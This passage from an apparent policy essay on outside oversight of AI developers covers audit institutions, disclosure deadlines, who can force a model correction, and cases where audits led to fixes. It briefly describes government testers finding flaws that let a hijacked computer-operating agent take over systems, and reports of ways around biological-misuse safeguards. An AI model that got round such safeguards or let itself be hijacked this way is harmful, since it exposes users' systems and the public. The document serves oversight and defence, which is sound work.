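Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) had warned of this kind of failure in *Outsider Oversight*. They compared audit systems in fields such as finance, the environment and health, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold the makers of algorithms accountable. The results depend on the institutions around the audit, including how auditors get access, who checks the auditors and what has to happen after a bad finding. The Illinois audit requirement improves on New York City's law on access, since auditors there get unredacted material, but it does less about what has to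 happen after a bad finding.

### Deadlines and the power to require a correction

A reviewer who can publish findings still needs to know when to do so, and software security has a useful custom for this. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The maker can't stop publication by doing nothing.

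A contract for an embedded evaluator could work similarly. The evaluator who found the slow weekend alarms would tell a senior safety employee, who would have ten working days to fix the problem or explain in writing why not. The matter would then go to the board. After 90 days the evaluator could publish the finding, leaving out details that would help someone evade the monitoring. A fault that could cause serious harm within days would need to reach the authorities much faster.

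State laws set reporting deadlines only for the worst events. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law will allow 72 hours. Developers would probably not have to report a weekend gap in monitoring under either law if it had not yet caused harm.

The people who might hear about a fault differ greatly in what they can do about it.

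| Who hears about the fault | What they can require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewer | Nothing, but may be able to publish | The contract |
| Customer, such as a hospital | Whatever its own contract provides | A small customer has little bargaining power |
| Developer's board | Any change, including a delayed release | It has to learn of the fault, and it also answers to investors |
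| California attorney general | A fine, through the courts, for breaking SB 53 | The act doesn't provide for orders to change a model |
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Measures to reduce a serious risk; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | It gained these powers only in August 2026 |

Among the outsiders in this table, only the Commission has an express power to have a faulty model changed or withdrawn. In the United States, general consumer protection laws may cover some cases, but a prosecutor would have to show that they apply. When an American reviewer's finding leads to a correction, it is therefore usually because the developer agrees with the finding or wants to avoid bad publicity.

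### Findings that led to changes

Publishing an audit's findings can be enough to get problems corrected. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph and found that they made by far the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions, and added two more companies. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

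| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies might have improved anyway, but the high error rates at Amazon and Kairos suggest the first audit made a difference. The follow-up used the same photographs, so the companies could have improved more on this test than in ordinary use. The auditors had no special access or legal power, but they could query the products, publish without permission and run the test again, and the fault was simple enough to state in a headline.

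Private reports can also lead to fixes, especially when the fault is in ordinary software. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI, a US government testing centre, found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent could take control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

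The UK AI Security Institute's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse took longer. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around the safeguards. Some led the company to change its software, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or trained its filters. The institute kept testing as the safeguards changed. Both cases come from OpenAI's own account, and the company had no incentive to draw attention to any reports it ignored.

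METR's reviews have mostly led to changes in documents. Anthropic added a missing test score to one risk report and agreed to correct its survey results in another. Those corrections are easy to confirm because anyone can compare the two versions. A repaired safeguard is harder to check from outside, so the reviewer who found the fault should be allowed to repeat the original test, try new variations and publish whether the repair worked.
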